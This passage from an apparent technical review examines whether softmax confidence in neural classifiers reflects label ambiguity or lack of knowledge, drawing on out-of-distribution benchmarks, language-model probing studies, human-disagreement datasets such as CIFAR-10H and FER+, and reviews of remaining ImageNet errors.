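They also searched for inputs that would get past the filter. They shrank the MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them and ran it on about 134 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each class looked like noisy versions of that digit, so the highest-scoring patterns shared something with the training data. This doesn't show how the network scores an average random pattern, though, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network was highly confident on noise.

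The same formula explains Hein and colleagues' theorem about inputs multiplied by a large number. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network eventually lengthens the feature vector, which pushes the softmax response towards 1. Pearce and colleagues reply that multiplication is an obvious way to turn a point on a plane into an outlier, but not an image, whose pixel values have a fixed range. They also consider such examples a poor guide to deep networks, because a network that classifies points on a plane has little to filter out. Unfamiliar data can therefore raise or lower the softmax response, depending on whether it produces longer or shorter feature vectors.

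### Where the mechanism fails

Pearce and colleagues next measured why softmax confidence falls short of a perfect AUROC. They considered three causes:

- **Saturation.** The softmax response can round to exactly 1 for many images, which makes it impossible to rank them. Dividing the logits by ten fixes this.
- **Extrapolation and ambiguity.** An unfamiliar image can land in a high-confidence region outside the training clusters. Ambiguous training images make this worse, because they have low confidence themselves and so shrink the region that counts as unusual.
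- **Feature overlap.** An unfamiliar image can have the same features as a training image, as in the feature collapse described earlier.

They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They also fitted a density score to the last layer's features. They attributed the density score's advantage over softmax entropy to extrapolation and ambiguity, and everything the density score still missed to feature overlap. Saturation did not worsen performance in these networks.

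| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Loss from extrapolation and ambiguity | Loss from feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

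(The published table has 0.7% for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the density score and the average both imply 10.7%.)

On average, overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation, which Pearce and colleagues say goes against common intuition in the field. Overlap was the larger problem for the three colour datasets, but extrapolation and ambiguity were the larger problem for the two greyscale ones. The method counts any weakness in the density estimate as overlap, so the overlap figures may be too high.

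If overlap is the main problem, richer features should help. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and trained it further on five specialised datasets, including satellite images, pets and flowers. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 0.995, and feature density averaged almost 1. This fits their explanation, but the network and the datasets both differed from those in the first experiment, and telling pets from satellite images may also be easy.

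*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class towards a single point, hurts out-of-distribution detection. Tight clusters are part of the ideal arrangement of features for classification, so this result also suggests that arranging features to best classify familiar images can discard information about unfamiliar ones.

### What a low score means when some images are ambiguous

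As Mukhoti and colleagues point out, standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, and this can raise a score's AUROC considerably.

Suppose a score puts every unfamiliar image below every clear one but cannot distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. If all the familiar images are clear, its AUROC is 1. If the test data changes so that half of them are ambiguous, the same score's AUROC drops to 0.75, and if all of them are, it drops to 0.5.

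Pearce and colleagues accept that their datasets have little aleatoric uncertainty, and note that Mukhoti and colleagues study tasks with much more. The two sets of results are compatible. The standard benchmarks show that unfamiliar inputs can lower the softmax response even when there is little ambiguity, which counts against the claim that it measures only aleatoric uncertainty. Dirty-MNIST, which contains ambiguous digits, shows that we can't tell from a low response alone which kind of uncertainty caused it.

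*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's output, which cross-entropy training minimizes. If the correct label is certain, this divergence equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. A softmax response of 0.5 on a clear image therefore implies an epistemic uncertainty of at least 0.69, because the correct class can't have a probability above 0.5. All the uncertainty in that output is epistemic, because a clear image has no aleatoric uncertainty.

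The inference fails when labels can be ambiguous. Suppose a network gives "1" and "7" a probability of 0.5 each. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if those are the true probabilities, but 0.69 if the image is plainly a 1. Tomov and colleagues prove that any output is compatible with both zero and large epistemic uncertainty. So no score computed from the output probabilities alone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty without further information about how ambiguous the inputs are.

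The proof covers inputs that have true label probabilities. A picture of a shirt given to a digit classifier has none, because no digit is correct.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues show both causes in one model with a controlled experiment in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026). They drew points on a plane from three overlapping classes, choosing the distributions so that they could calculate the true ambiguity at every position. They then moved a test point from the middle of the three classes, through the centre of one class and out into empty space.

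To measure epistemic uncertainty, they retrained the model with each possible label for the test point and recorded how much the probability of that label rose. The rise is smaller when the model has plenty of nearby data. The table gives averages over five random datasets. True ambiguity ranges from 0 when the label is certain to 1 when all three classes are equally likely, and softmax entropy is shown as a fraction of its maximum.

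| Position of the test point | True ambiguity | Softmax entropy | Epistemic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the three classes | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Centre of one class | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Far beyond that class | 0 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Softmax entropy is close to its maximum in the first position, where the three labels are almost equally likely, and in the last, where the label is certain but the model has no training data.

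On another path, the true ambiguity stayed at 0.50 while the test point moved away from the data, and softmax entropy rose from 0.69 to 0.99. Only epistemic uncertainty can explain that rise. But entropy doesn't always follow epistemic uncertainty. When Zargarbashi and colleagues kept the test point in the middle and moved the classes closer together, more data surrounded the point and the epistemic measure fell from 0.28 to 0.06, while the average entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.92.

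The controlled study's result depends on its model. The model's logits come from the distance to fixed points near the data, so they shrink far from the data and the probabilities become nearly equal. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, shows a different pattern for an ordinary neural network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. The network's uncertainty is highest near the boundary between the classes and doesn't spread out enough as the data becomes sparse. The controlled study therefore shows that softmax entropy can mix both kinds of uncertainty, but not that it does in every classifier.

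### What the softmax function discards

The output probabilities can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but the overall level of the logits, which the softmax function discards, might help. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels when the softmax function divides by the sum. The cat photograph's logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give a softmax response of 0.66, and so do logits of 12.0, 11.0 and 10.1.

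The negative energy keeps this information. In its simplest form it is the logarithm of the sum that the softmax function divides by:

negative energy = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The negative energy is 2.4 for the first set of logits and 12.4 for the second. This is how the two CIFAR-100 images described earlier could have almost the same softmax response but very different negative energies. Both images belonged to the network's classes, so the example shows that energy can reveal an error, but it doesn't show that energy detects out-of-distribution images.

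Akhavan Attar and colleagues also tested whether energy is useful across a whole dataset by using it to adjust prediction sets, which are lists of possible classes that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. For one standard method on CIFAR-100, the average set shrank from 25.8 classes to 22.9 at a probability of 99%, but only from 3.17 to 3.16 at 90%. The level of the logits therefore adds some information about which images are difficult, mainly when the sets have to cover the hardest ones.

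Akhavan Attar and colleagues present energy as a measure of epistemic uncertainty because a classifier's logits can be read as defining a probability density over inputs. Energy is the negative logarithm of that density, up to a constant. But cross-entropy training doesn't directly fit this density to the real one. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all of an image's logits, with a different constant for each image, would change the energies and leave the loss the same.

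Energy also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Akhavan Attar and colleagues expect low negative energy for both ambiguous and unfamiliar images. In the three-class example above, negative energy is 4.0 for the typical image, 2.7 for the ambiguous image and 1.4 for the unfamiliar image with weak features. Energy therefore ranks the unfamiliar image as the most doubtful, whereas softmax response ranks the ambiguous one as the most doubtful. So energy can give more weight to unfamiliarity, but it doesn't separate it from ambiguity. That may help explain why Mukhoti and colleagues found almost no difference between energy and softmax entropy on CIFAR-10.

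### Separating the two inside language models

A language model is also a classifier. At each step, it uses softmax to assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples about a Swedish lake. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model's uncertainty about it is epistemic. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so uncertainty about the next word is mostly aleatoric.

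Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next token in ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in. They ran a small LLaMA model (7 billion parameters) and a large one (30 or 65 billion) on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, and selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and as aleatoric if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one.

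They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the small model's internal activations to predict which of the two cases applied. It separated them with an AUROC of 0.94 for the 30-billion-parameter model and 0.93 for the 65-billion-parameter one. The best threshold on the small model's own entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54, largely because the experiment selected tokens with similar entropy. Still, the results show that the same output entropy can come from either kind of uncertainty, and that the activations contain information about which one it is.

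Ahdritz and colleagues tried to rule out simple explanations. They balanced the two groups by the preceding token, since some tokens make the next one easy to predict. They also tested the probe for the 30-billion-parameter model on text unlike its training data. Its AUROC was 0.82 on computer code, 0.79 on multilingual parliamentary records and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums.

The task was easier than a real application because they left out tokens for which the large model's entropy fell between the two cases. When they included these tokens, the accuracy of the probe for the 65-billion-parameter model dropped from the high 80s to about 75%. The labels are also imperfect, since the large model has gaps in its knowledge and may be uncertain about something that has a definite answer.

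They also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model. They completed the text with one of the model's own guesses, put the result in front of the original text, and checked whether the model then copied the guess. They reasoned that a model should be easier to influence when it lacks knowledge than when several answers are possible. For the 7-billion-parameter model, with the 30-billion-parameter model as the reference, this raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.71. The method failed for Pythia, another family of models, where the AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.54.

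Tomov and colleagues later tested such methods on questions with several correct answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", which can be answered with heat, fuel or oxygen. They estimated the true probability of each answer from how often the fact appears in English Wikipedia, which let them calculate the epistemic uncertainty of each model's answers. They built two datasets this way, AmbigQA* with 2,553 questions and MAQA* with 468, and compared the results with those on TriviaQA, whose questions have one correct answer.

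The table shows how well four measures ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance level. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, or two ensembles of three models each. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping those with the same meaning.

| Measure | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
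| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

The first two measures are the most similar to the softmax response and softmax entropy. They worked well when each question had one answer but were close to chance on MAQA*, as expected from the proof about output probabilities. Mutual information did no better, although it is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

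The tasks differed, so the weak results for probes don't necessarily contradict those of Ahdritz and colleagues. Ahdritz and colleagues asked whether a token had essentially one likely value or many. Tomov and colleagues asked how far a model's answers were from the true probabilities when most questions had several answers. A model's activations may reveal that a question is ambiguous without revealing how well the model knows the possible answers. Tomov and colleagues conclude that the activations contain no further signal about epistemic uncertainty, which is stronger than their evidence allows. A probe can also fail because it is too simple or was trained on too few examples, and MAQA* is small.

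Several papers try to detect ambiguity directly. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compares a model's activations on ambiguous sentences with its activations on unambiguous rewrites, separately for different types of ambiguity, such as ambiguous words and grammar. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines activations with several uncertainty scores to classify ambiguity and predict errors. One of those scores uses the energy of the raw logits, because semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) instead estimates epistemic uncertainty, by randomly mixing a model's last few layers of activations and measuring the entropy of the resulting predictions.

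## Whether softmax response follows human disagreement

If softmax response measures aleatoric uncertainty, it should be low on images that people label differently. Researchers can test this on images that many people have labelled. The share of people who choose each class estimates the true probability of that label, and the entropy of those shares measures human disagreement.

The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same images, one from least to most human disagreement and the other from highest to lowest softmax response. The correlation is 1 if the orderings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because only the order counts, a network can have a high correlation even if its softmax response is much too high on ambiguous images, as long as it is even higher on clear ones.

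### Three datasets with several labels per image

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) presents CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each image received 47 to 63 labels, 51 on average. Online workers each sorted 200 images into the ten classes. Every 20 trials included an obvious image as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 × 32 pixels. People make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct objects that 50 labels per image would reveal little disagreement.

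ImageNet-ReaL contains labels from several annotators for ImageNet images. FER+ contains small greyscale photographs of faces. Up to ten people labelled each face with one of eight categories: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt.

### How well the scores match the votes

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 ways of measuring uncertainty on ImageNet, all with the same network architecture. Nearly all had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels. The output of an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy was also in this range, so more elaborate methods, such as ensembles, improved little on it.

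Only the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, was unrelated to human disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this a strength, because a measure of unfamiliarity should not change with ambiguity. The distance's correlation with the ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested the standard decomposition of an ensemble's uncertainty into average entropy (aleatoric) and mutual information (epistemic). Across the 12 methods that allow this decomposition, the two parts had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer training images in the regions where labels are ambiguous, which raises epistemic uncertainty there too. They estimated this unavoidable part by correlating human label entropy with each method's epistemic uncertainty,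 and found a correlation of at most 0.45. The much higher correlation between the two parts suggests that they largely measure the same thing. The supposedly epistemic part also followed human disagreement quite well.

A correlation with human disagreement does not show that a score measures only aleatoric uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is also higher for ambiguous images, a score that measured only epistemic uncertainty would correlate with human disagreement too.

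Changing the amount of training data gives more direct evidence. Mucsányi and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the same images, whose true ambiguity is fixed. The average softmax entropy of ensemble members fell from 0.235 to 0.103 to 0.084 as the training set grew. Something other than ambiguity must have caused the fall, and the obvious candidate is epistemic uncertainty. But softmax entropy hardly changed in a similar experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, so the effect seems to depend on the network and how it is trained.

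*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares eight image classifiers with human votes. The classifiers are pretrained networks from three families, trained further on CIFAR-10 or FER+. The table shows correlations between low confidence and high human disagreement.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 3,572 |
| Human labels per image | About 51 | Up to 10 |
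| Average human disagreement, from 0 to 1 | 0.075 | 0.247 |
| Correlation with softmax response, single networks | 0.24–0.35 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Correlation with softmax entropy, averaged over eight networks | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Images on which people all agree | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Images on which all networks agree but people do not | 50.4% | 33.5% |

Singh and Pakrashi conclude that model uncertainty largely does not track human ambiguity. The last row worries them most, because a system that relied on agreement between models would classify those images automatically.

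### Why agreement between networks is a poor test

The last row of the table counts predicted classes, not softmax responses. Suppose 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog. A perfect classifier would output 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Eight such classifiers would all predict "cat", so the table would count the image as one where the networks agree and people don't, even though every softmax response was right. The 50.4% and 33.5% are therefore not evidence against the aleatoric reading.

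Singh and Pakrashi also selected the images whose softmax response, averaged over the eight networks, was above 0.95. These made up 84.0% of CIFAR-10H and 49.1% of FER+. Human disagreement on them was still 0.057 and 0.156, and Singh and Pakrashi conclude that a threshold does little to remove ambiguity. But their figures also imply that disagreement on the remaining images was two to three times as high, at about 0.17 for CIFAR-10H and 0.33 for FER+. The threshold therefore does separate images with more disagreement from images with less, although many images above it still have some disagreement.

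### How slips and ties affect the numbers

With 51 raters, a lack of unanimity is only a weak sign of ambiguity. Suppose each rater has a 1% chance of clicking the wrong label on a clear image. The chance that all 51 get it right is 0.99⁵¹, or 60%, so about 40% of clear images would show some disagreement. With a 2% chance of error, 64% of clear images would, which is the same as the share of all CIFAR-10H images that show any disagreement. The attention checks would not have excluded such raters, because they allowed up to a quarter of the answers to be wrong.

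Slips probably don't explain all the disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi found that the second most common label was often a plausible alternative, such as horse for deer or dog for cat. But the average disagreement of 0.075 is small, about what two dissenting votes out of 51 would produce. Slips matter less for FER+, where 72% of images show disagreement. With ten raters, a 1% slip rate would cause disagreement on about 10% of clear images.

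Slips also limit how strongly even an excellent score can correlate with human disagreement. Suppose 90% of the images are clear, and slips alone determine which of those show more disagreement. Suppose also that a score ranks every ambiguous image as more uncertain than every clear one and orders the ambiguous images correctly, but its order among the clear images is unrelated to the slips. The rank correlation would then be only 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. If 80% of the images were clear, it would be about 0.49.

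The correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H are close to this range, so softmax response may still track ambiguity well. However, a worse score would give the same correlations if more of the images were truly ambiguous. A useful check would be to split the raters into two groups and measure how well disagreement in one predicts disagreement in the other.

Ties have a smaller effect. All images with unanimous labels have a human entropy of zero, so a score that gives every image a different value cannot reach a rank correlation of 1 with human entropy. If a share t of the images is tied at zero and the others all differ, the highest possible rank correlation is √(1 − t³). For CIFAR-10H, where 35.7% of images have unanimous labels, that is 0.98. Ties lower the limit substantially only when most images are tied. If 80% were tied, it would be 0.70. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that ties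 also rule out a correlation of 1 on ImageNet-ReaL, but they do not know the limit there.

### When human disagreement is not ambiguity

People can disagree because they lack knowledge. Weiss and colleagues treat human disagreement as equivalent to true ambiguity only in simple domains that people know perfectly. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) uses the BlueBirds dataset, which has 108 photographs, each labeled by 39 online workers as showing either an Indigo Bunting or a Blue Grosbeak. Many of the disagreements probably arose because most people know little about these two similar species. If an ornithologist could identify the bird with certainty, a high softmax response would be appropriate even if the workers disagreed.

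Networks and people may also use different information to classify the same image. A network can learn that certain colours or textures go with a class, even if people never notice them. People can use what they know about animals and vehicles from outside the dataset. So a network may be able to identify an image that people disagree about, or fail to identify one they agree on.

On the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images where the networks agreed and people did not, most of the networks misclassified only eight. This suggests that nearly all of those images had a recoverable label and that high confidence was often justified. Confident agreement was less reliable on the corresponding 1,195 FER+ images, where most of the networks misclassified 103, or 9%.

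Singh and Pakrashi reply that correct predictions are not enough, because nobody knows the correct label when a system is in use and people have to rely on the uncertainty score to decide which cases need review. This is a fair reason to check a score against human labels before using it in fields such as medicine. The argument doesn't settle whether the score measures aleatoric uncertainty, because a case can merit a second opinion even if its label isn't truly ambiguous.

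A facial expression, unlike a bird, may have no better label than the one people perceive. Disagreement about a face may therefore be closer to true label ambiguity, although ten votes give only a rough estimate of it.

### How training labels change the score

In the earlier 70/30 example, the optimal softmax response was 0.7 when the training labels matched people's individual choices and 1.0 when they recorded only the majority vote. The value of 1.0 assumes a group so large that the more common label always wins.

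In a small group the minority label sometimes wins, so the optimum falls in between. The table gives the optimal softmax response when people choose between two classes and ties are broken at random:

| Share of people choosing the more common label | One random person's label | Majority of 10 | Majority of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

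A majority vote therefore makes the network too confident about ambiguous images, and a larger group makes the problem worse.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show this with three clusters of points on a plane. In the middle cluster, the true label probabilities are 70% and 30%. They trained a network on majority-vote labels, then measured its calibration error, the average gap between its softmax response and how often its predictions match the labels. The error was 3.25% against the majority-vote labels, but 6.26% against labels drawn from the true probabilities.

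They then applied temperature scaling and chose its constant using the majority-vote labels. This made the network more confident, which reduced its error against the majority votes to 1.11% but raised its error against the true probabilities to 9.64%.

Tao and colleagues also tested a network on CIFAR-10H, using 5,000 images to choose the temperature and the other 5,000 to measure the error against the human labels. Majority-vote labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an error of 4.29%. One randomly drawn human label per image gave a temperature of about 3.17 and an error of 1.53%. Using all the human labels reduced the error only slightly, to 1.51%. So one randomly drawn label per image is enough to correct the overall level of confidence.

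Correcting the overall level doesn't help the network identify which images are ambiguous. Another of their methods, which uses no record of human disagreement and assumes that every image has some, reduced the error to 1.57%. Temperature scaling leaves the order of the images unchanged when there are two classes, and can change it somewhat when there are more. It could therefore remove most of the calibration error while barely changing the rank correlation with human disagreement.

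Training on human labels can do more. Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on part of CIFAR-10H with different kinds of labels. They then measured the cross-entropy between the networks' outputs and the human labels on images left out of this extra training. These are the results for one of their networks, PyramidNet:

| Labels used for further training | Cross-entropy with human labels |
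|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 labels | 0.51 |
| Average human votes for the image's class | 0.36 |
| All human votes for the image | 0.28 |
| Single human labels drawn at random | 0.28 |

The lowest possible value is the entropy of the human labels, about 0.17 based on the average disagreement Singh and Pakrashi report. Training on human votes therefore reduced the excess over this minimum by roughly two thirds, from about 0.34 to 0.11.

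More than half of the improvement came from labels that were the same for every image in a class. Such labels can show that people sometimes confuse cats with dogs, but not which cats look like dogs. The further drop from 0.36 to 0.28 shows that the network also learned something about individual images. So part of the mismatch between softmax outputs and human votes comes from the standard labels, and training on labels that reflect disagreement can reduce it.

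### Why FER+ shows the closer match

Singh and Pakrashi trained the FER+ networks on majority votes and the CIFAR-10 networks on the dataset's single labels. The FER+ networks matched human disagreement better, although the calculation for the 70/30 image might suggest that they would match it less well. This difference has several likely causes.

Training on majority votes can inflate a classifier's confidence without changing how it ranks the images. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified case with two classes and a linear classifier, in which all the labellers follow the same underlying rule but make random errors. With enough training data, using majority votes from m labellers multiplies the classifier's logits by a factor roughly proportional to √m, without changing their relative sizes. The softmax response is then too high, but it is still lowest for the images people disagree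 about most. Rank correlation depends only on order, so this overconfidence doesn't lower it. Deep networks don't satisfy the assumptions of the proof, so it shows only how a good correlation could arise.

FER+ labels also come from small groups. When the training label is the majority vote of ten people, the optimal softmax response is 0.73 for an image that splits opinion 60/40 and 0.90 for one that splits it 70/30, so the labels still carry some information about ambiguity. CIFAR-10's single labels may not carry more, because they aren't random draws from the people who labelled CIFAR-10H, and Cheng and colleagues say they combine several pieces of feedback per image. Comparing the two datasets is therefore closer to comparing two kinds of cleaned label than to comparing majority votes with individual opinions.

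The amount of disagreement probably matters as well. Disagreement is more than three times as high in FER+ as in CIFAR-10H, and it covers a much wider range across images. A smaller share of FER+ images therefore have a rank by disagreement that depends on annotators' slips, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

The match between softmax response and human disagreement may also partly reflect epistemic uncertainty. The networks are less accurate on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi's two MobileNetV3 networks classified 78% and 79% of its images correctly, compared with 93% and 95% on CIFAR-10. People disagree most about contempt, disgust and fear, and the networks disagree with one another most about the same emotions. If the training data has few examples of these expressions, the networks may be uncertain for lack of data, which would raise the correlation with human disagreement.

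Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the better match is related to FER+'s use of several annotators. Their experiment can't show this, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. Testing the effect of the labels requires training the same networks on the same images with different labels, as Peterson and colleagues did.

### Looking at the least certain images

The studies above start with images that people disagree about and test whether the score is low. Weiss and colleagues instead started with the 300 MNIST test images that had the highest softmax entropy, and identified only 18 of them as potentially ambiguous.

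Softmax entropy could be good at finding ambiguous digits and still produce this 6% if such digits are rare. If the 10,000 test images contained only 18 ambiguous ones, a score that ranked all 18 in its top 300 would also give 6%, because the other 282 images would have to be unambiguous.

The clear digits among the other 282 images are more informative, because their high entropy can't be aleatoric. They show that softmax entropy can be high on an unambiguous image of a familiar kind. Weiss and colleagues don't report how many of the 282 were clear, so we can't tell from this check how common such cases are.

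## The case that errors come mainly from label ambiguity

More data and larger models can reduce a classifier's excess error but not the Bayes error. As data and models grow, a rising share of the remaining errors should be ones that even the best possible classifier would make, and those occur on ambiguous inputs.

Suppose ambiguity alone causes an error rate of 2% on some task. A weak model with an excess error of 18% is wrong 20% of the time, and a tenth of its errors are unavoidable. If better training reduces the excess error to 2%, half of its errors are unavoidable. If the excess error falls to 0.2%, the share is 91%.

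Researchers who argue from this limit say that epistemic uncertainty becomes small compared with aleatoric uncertainty when data is plentiful. They restrict this claim to test inputs that resemble the training data, because more data of the same kind teaches a model little about other inputs.

It also doesn't show how close real models are to the limit. If ambiguity caused an error rate of only 0.1%, a model with an excess error of 2% would make 95% of its errors for other reasons. The best evidence comes from reviews of the mistakes that very accurate models still make, mostly on ImageNet.

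### What reviewers found in the remaining ImageNet mistakes

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. For about 20,000 of them, earlier researchers had listed every class they considered correct. *When does dough become a bagel?*, by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, used this subset to evaluate a large classifier called ViT-3B. The classifier's predictions matched a listed class 96.3% of the time, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

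A panel of five people examined all 676 and discussed as a group any new predictions they disagreed about. They sometimes did extensive research. When the model labelled a yellow car a taxi, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of the same taxi model there.

"When Does Dough Become a Bagel?" counts 298 of the model's 676 apparent errors (44%) as not clear mistakes, because the prediction was right, the case was unclear, or the recorded label was wrong. In the example that gives the paper its title, the model labeled a piece of unbaked bagel dough as a bagel.

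Of the other 378, about 41% were "major" mistakes, which anyone who understood the classes would find obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The rest were "minor", such as confusing two similar breeds of dog, and some were so subtle that experts might argue about them. Major mistakes made up 23% of the original 676, and minor ones made up 33%.

So the position has some support, but the 44% overstates it. Real ambiguity can explain the unclear cases and the subtlest minor mistakes, but not the major mistakes. The panel didn't count either of the first two groups separately.

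The panel also sorted the 378 mistakes by type:

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock predicted as a sundial |
| Similar to something not on the class list | 14.3% | A chinchilla predicted as a hamster |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | A desk with a mouse and monitor predicted as a desktop computer, with no computer in view |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | An odd-looking stove predicted as a hamper |

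A dog that is hard to identify still has a breed, so the first row doesn't necessarily show label ambiguity. The label is ambiguous only if the photograph doesn't contain enough information to determine the breed, and the categories don't record whether it does.

If the limit argument is right, a smaller share of a better model's mistakes should be obvious ones, which the study can partly test. Greedy Soups, a more accurate model, had 249 mistakes after the same kind of review, and 36% were major, compared with 41% for the less accurate model. The difference was not statistically significant. Major and minor mistakes both became rarer, at roughly similar rates. But with only two models of similar accuracy, the study could easily have missed a gradual shift.

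Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. Of these mistakes, 36 were confusions between similar classes, 15 came from spurious correlations, 12 involved objects missing from the class list and 5 involved unusual examples. A fine-tuned version of CoCa, which was not used to select the images, classified 42 of the 68 correctly. If one network classifies an image correctly, the other networks' errors on it are hard to attribute to ambiguity.

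Human performance gives another rough check. On 1,000 images, the best human labeller in an earlier study was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.8% for ViT-3B and 98.6% for Greedy Soups. The human did worse than both models on animals and other organisms (95.4%) but better than both on objects (99.0%, against 98.1% and 98.8%). Since the models recovered the labels for organisms, the human's errors there came largely from a lack of knowledge. For objects, the human's score suggests that ambiguity causes errors on at most about 1% of images, so roughly half of ViT-3B's errors there were avoidable. The gap between Greedy Soups and the human on objects could be a single image.

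Some of ImageNet's labels can't be predicted from the image. The review confirmed that 797 validation images, or 1.6%, have exact duplicates in the training set, and found that every one is labelled differently there. A model that memorised its training data perfectly would get all 797 wrong. But this figure doesn't measure how often labels vary, because the dataset's makers may already have removed duplicates whose labels matched.

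### Sorting the errors of 962 models

Expert panels classify errors too slowly to compare many models, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues built a program to do it and ran it on 962 models (*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*).

The program first accepts any prediction that means the same as the recorded label or includes it, such as "tusker" for an African elephant. It then accepts predictions that match another object in the picture. For each remaining error, it looks for an explanation in a fixed order:

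1. The prediction and the label belong to the same group of similar classes. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand.
2. The image shows something that resembles the predicted class but isn't on ImageNet's list.
3. The earlier panel had judged the image an unusual example of its class.
4. The two classes often appear together in photographs, which suggests a spurious correlation.

Anything left over is an unexplained failure.

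Other objects in the picture accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors against the original labels. Among the remaining errors, confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% for organisms and 50% for man-made objects. Unexplained failures made up a smaller share of errors in more accurate models. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as fast above 93% accuracy as below it.

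This looks like what the limit argument predicts, and 962 models provide a much better test than two. However, an explained error need not involve ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, a model labeled a French horn as a cornet. The program counts the error as minor because both are brass instruments, but a musician would have no doubt about the correct label.

The program also chooses the mildest explanation that fits. Of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, it left 62 unexplained and agreed with the human panel on 73% of the others. It recognised only 7 of the 52 mistakes that the panel attributed to spurious correlations. I therefore think the trend shows that better models' wrong answers are closer to the right ones, but not that the right answers are uncertain.

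### Four kinds of label problem

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong labels, overlapping or ambiguous class definitions, duplicate images, and differences between the training and validation images. Because of these differences, even ImageNet's own test doesn't fully meet the condition of the limit argument.

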